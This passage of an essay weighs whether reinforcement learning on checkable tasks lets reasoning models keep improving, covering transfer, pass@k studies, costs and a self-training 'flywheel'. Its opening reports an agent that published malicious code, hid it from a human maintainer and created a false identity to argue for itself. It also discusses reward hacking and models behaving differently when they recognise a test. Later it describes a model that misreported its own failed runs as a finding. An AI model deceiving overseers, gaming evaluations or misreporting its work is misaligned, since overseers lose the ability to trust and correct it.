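Two years later, Kotenkov's "not yet" was out of date, because an AI agent had deceived a person who was trying to stop it, which o1 did not do in the hacking exercise. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's account of the incident, which happened in a recent safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. The agent, based on Anthropic's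 model Claude, published malicious code to complete its task. When a human maintainer intervened, it concealed what it had done and created a false identity to argue on its behalf.

Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, traced the problem to the way developers train models. Training rewards a model for scoring well, which is not the same as helping people in the way they intended. As models become more capable, they learn to game the grading. Christiano and Hinton were criticizing training on human ratings, but the criticism also applies to the checkable tasks used for reasoning models. A program that compares answers is harder to sway with flattery than a person is, but it still checks only what developers built it to check.

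Testing also becomes less reliable. In Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano warns that models can become aware they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Apollo had seen an early form of this in o1-preview. If models behave better when tested than elsewhere, a reassuring result could mean either that a model is safe or that it has recognised the test.

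Christiano told his audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him describing this as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than a private individual could stop the US military. This is a forecast, and neither the Claude case nor the tests of o1 can establish when a takeover might happen.

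In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models. He did not think that any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving one another. People would then depend on models to generate and check the safety research as well as the training data in Kotenkov's flywheel.

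## Where sceptics disagree and what the evidence shows

Sceptics doubted that most fields could provide a way to tell good work from bad, which a data flywheel needs. They accepted that o1 was much better at mathematics and code, but questioned whether the gains would spread to other work, whether the training created new abilities or only made existing ones more reliable, and whether the flywheel would keep working at an affordable cost.

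### Rewards that most fields lack

In his November 2024 essay *The Problem with Reasoners*, Aidan McLaughlin guessed that OpenAI had trained o1 on tasks with checkable answers, and objected that most work offers no such clear and frequent rewards. In high school, he had wondered how to train an AI to write philosophy essays. A teacher's marks could serve as the reward, but then the AI would never surpass the teacher, and real breakthroughs in philosophy are too rare to serve as the reward instead.

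Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, gives the same reason for the industry's focus on mathematics and code, where software can grade answers on a huge scale. A person who spent five minutes marking each of the 5.3 million answers from R1-Zero's training would need about 245 working years. Real-world feedback can be slower still. In Barber's *Will Scaling Reasoning Models Like o3 and R1 Unlock Superhuman Reasoning?*, Jacob Buckman, the founder of Manifest AI, thinks that search can surpass humans in general, but that most real fields are expensive to simulate and have no clear test of success.

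OpenAI hoped that training on checkable tasks would improve the model at everything else. McLaughlin thought it would not, and pointed to OpenAI's own comparison, in which o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o at personal writing and no better at editing text, at six times the price. He also compared R1's reasoning about a haiku with that of an ordinary model told to think step by step, and could not tell which was which. One haiku is weak evidence, but DeepSeek's figures are stronger and tend to support his view. R1's first large round of reinforcement learning improved its mathematics far more than its performance on general user preferences.

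McLaughlin also complained about the length of the models' chains of thought. The longest he had seen from o1-preview and o1-mini ran to about 10,000 tokens. When he raised this with OpenAI's reasoning team, they told him that more reinforcement learning would fix it. He feared that so much training on mathematics would weaken the model's other skills.

He expected transformative AI soon and wanted developers to keep building larger models, so he was not a sceptic about AI in general. His prediction that AI would stay at GPT-4's level in fields such as corporate strategy and philosophy applied only if developers built reasoning models instead of larger ones. He joined OpenAI in January 2025.

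The pseudonymous writer gwern accepted more of Kotenkov's argument. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), gwern wrote that much of the point of a model like o1 was to produce training data for the next one, after developers had removed the dead ends from its successful attempts. But gwern doubted "far transfer", or improvement on tasks very unlike those in training. Until someone demonstrated it, the method might be a trick that raised benchmark scores once before progress returned to its usual pace. gwern also worried about grading, because even a perfect proof checker can only verify that a theorem is true, not that it is worth having.

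### Whether the gains transfer

The first test came a month after McLaughlin's essay, when OpenAI announced o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7 per cent of 100 puzzles that the organisation had not made public, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent. ARC Prize called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. OpenAI also announced a score of about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, though a mathematics score is weak evidence about transfer.

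The puzzle result is weaker evidence of transfer than it first appears. OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75 per cent of the benchmark's public training tasks, so it had already seen puzzles of this type, though not the ones it was tested on. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training and could not say how much it had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC puzzles also have definite answers, so even a result without that training would only have shown transfer from one checkable task to another.

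The test did undercut McLaughlin's point about length, and showed that OpenAI's team was right that models could learn to think for longer. ARC Prize's token counts work out to roughly 56,000 tokens per attempt, more than five times the longest chain McLaughlin had seen from o1.

By late 2026, models had gone far beyond contest mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the best score in July 2025 had been about 5 per cent. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reported that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, on 20 November.

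These results show that training on checkable tasks produces more than skill at exams. But the sceptics expected the method to work in mathematics, so the results cannot refute their doubts about whether the gains transfer to other fields. A lead in mathematics does not even guarantee a lead in software, where computers can also do much of the grading. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

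Work that people have to judge is a better test. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks from its own work and marked the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. A score of 100 would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart even when given many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

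Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on work that people had to judge, not even the two that led Epoch's combined index of benchmarks.

McLaughlin predicted this unevenness, but the stagnation he warned of has not happened. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, including architecture, video and audio, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, while the best agent when the index began did so on 2.5 per cent. Some of that improvement comes from better software around the models. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable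 5.2 for something impressive to show readers and thought the video it made in one attempt was about as good as a human expert's. He calls such models "almost" AGI and says their gaps have become hard to describe.

The cause of the improvement is much harder to identify. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so any of them could explain a better essay from Astra. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking Barriers* that earlier academic studies tested models in the same fields that developers had used to train them, which cannot show whether the training helps in other fields.

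A controlled experiment could settle the matter. Researchers would take one pretrained model, train a copy of it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone, and ask people to grade both versions on writing, strategy and research plans without knowing which was which. The sceptics would be wrong if the trained copy did better on all of these tasks and kept improving with more training. If it was better only at mathematics and code, they would be right, and the recent gains in other areas must have come from something else. Barber asked researchers to propose experiments that would distinguish weak transfer from strong.

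### New abilities or better selection

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had so far only made models more reliable at problems they could already solve. For example, a model that solved a problem once in 50 attempts before training might solve it every second attempt afterwards, which makes it far more useful.

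The study used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, the trained models beat the base models they came from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The same reversal appeared in programming and in mathematics with pictures.

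A made-up case with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves the first problem in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. Training raises the first rate to 60 per cent and lowers the second to zero.

| | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is five times as good on a single try, but it can no longer solve one problem that the base model could. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern. Training raised the success rate on many problems towards 100 per cent, but it also increased the number that the model never solved. In one run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

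With enough attempts, a model could guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 out of 25.

They also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, using

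perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 2 means the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one half. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model and resembled the answers the base model was already most likely to write. This check covered only two contest problems, so it is weaker evidence for the argument than the pass@k curves.

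The largest model in these mathematics experiments had 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title, which continues "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum orders tasks, usually from easy to hard. This should help because DeepSeek's method learns nothing from a problem that the model always fails, but easier problems of the same kind can teach the model enough to solve it occasionally.

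The distinction between ability and selection also weakens as tasks get longer. If a proof needs 30 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete it about once in a billion attempts. If training raises that figure to 95 per cent, the model will succeed about once in five. The base model could technically write the proof before training, but too rarely to be useful to a mathematician. Yue and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, since random typing would eventually produce any solution, so they kept to at most a couple of thousand attempts. Their results show that base models can solve more problems than a single answer suggests, but cannot show that this holds for proofs that run to many pages.

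Solutions to open problems are useful evidence here because no earlier text contained them. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of these were full solutions and only 21 per cent were counterexamples. A counterexample disproves a general statement with a single case, so it is the kind of result to expect from a long blind search. Most of the results were general proofs, which are hard to attribute to luck over many guesses.

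In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a manifold, a space that looks flat at close range, with a looser object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model had used this old technique in new places, on two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", and also recalls the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. A definition of new ability that excludes combining known methods would also exclude a good deal of human mathematics.

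These results still do not show what reinforcement learning contributed, because OpenAI has not published what the base model can do with many attempts. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of AI reasoning "far from settled", even though an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in one shot that May. Testing this would require giving a frontier base model and its trained version the same large computing budget on new, long problems. If the trained model solved many that the base model never did, and its advantage grew with further training, Yue and colleagues' result would apply only to small models and short training runs.

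### The flywheel and its cost

The o3 puzzle test is the clearest public record of what extra thinking costs. ARC Prize revised its prices in December 2025, using the rate for o3-pro:

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

Each attempt was about the same length in both runs, so the extra money went to more attempts rather than longer chains of thought. The extra attempts raised the score by 11.8 points, or about five points for every tenfold increase in computation. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

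*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* estimates that the cost of running models drops about tenfold a year. At that rate, the $4,560 puzzle would cost less than $5 after three years. Cheaper computation lowers the price of every gain in score, but each further gain still costs many times as much as the one before.

The costs look more favourable in mathematics. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's 372 results took $100 to $1,000 of computation. However, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about $1,100 to $10,800, which is still little for an open problem. Willison (2026) had raised the same issue about an earlier set of ten results, noting that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

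The flywheel would change these calculations, because a developer could pay for a thousand attempts once, train the next model on the best of them, and have a model that often succeeds at the first try. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* uses the term "iterated distillation" for repeating this process, and says it may speed up progress towards AGI. It also warns that policymakers may then know less about the best models, because companies would be using their computation internally.

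Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on R1's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, so a model can learn something new from another model's text. But the teacher was much stronger than the student, the reverse of what the flywheel needs. Their finding on reinforcement learning is less encouraging for Kotenkov. If each round narrows the range of problems a model can solve, later rounds will have fewer new solutions to collect, and the loop will slow down. Increasing the number of attempts per question in training from 8 to 32 helped only slightly. Yue and colleagues suggested better exploration and letting models act in an environment that responds to them, which would bring in information the model did not already have.

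In a stronger kind of flywheel, models would do the research as well as write the training data. Epoch's tests of its own work give some idea of how far off that was in autumn 2026. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models being tested. If nobody caught it, the same mistake in a training programme could misdirect the development of a successor model.

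These tests measured models working alone, but a laboratory can assign people to the parts of the work that models do badly. Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis was this kind of collaboration. The flywheel can therefore start before models can run a whole research project, though its speed will be limited by how fast people can check its output.

A developer could test whether the gains last by training two parallel lines of models over several generations. One line would learn from its predecessors' checked solutions, and the other would get the same amount of computation without them. If the first line's advantage on new tasks held steady or grew with each generation, Kotenkov's flywheel would be real. If the advantage appeared mostly in the first generation and then shrank, gwern's suspicion of a one-off trick would be closer to the truth.
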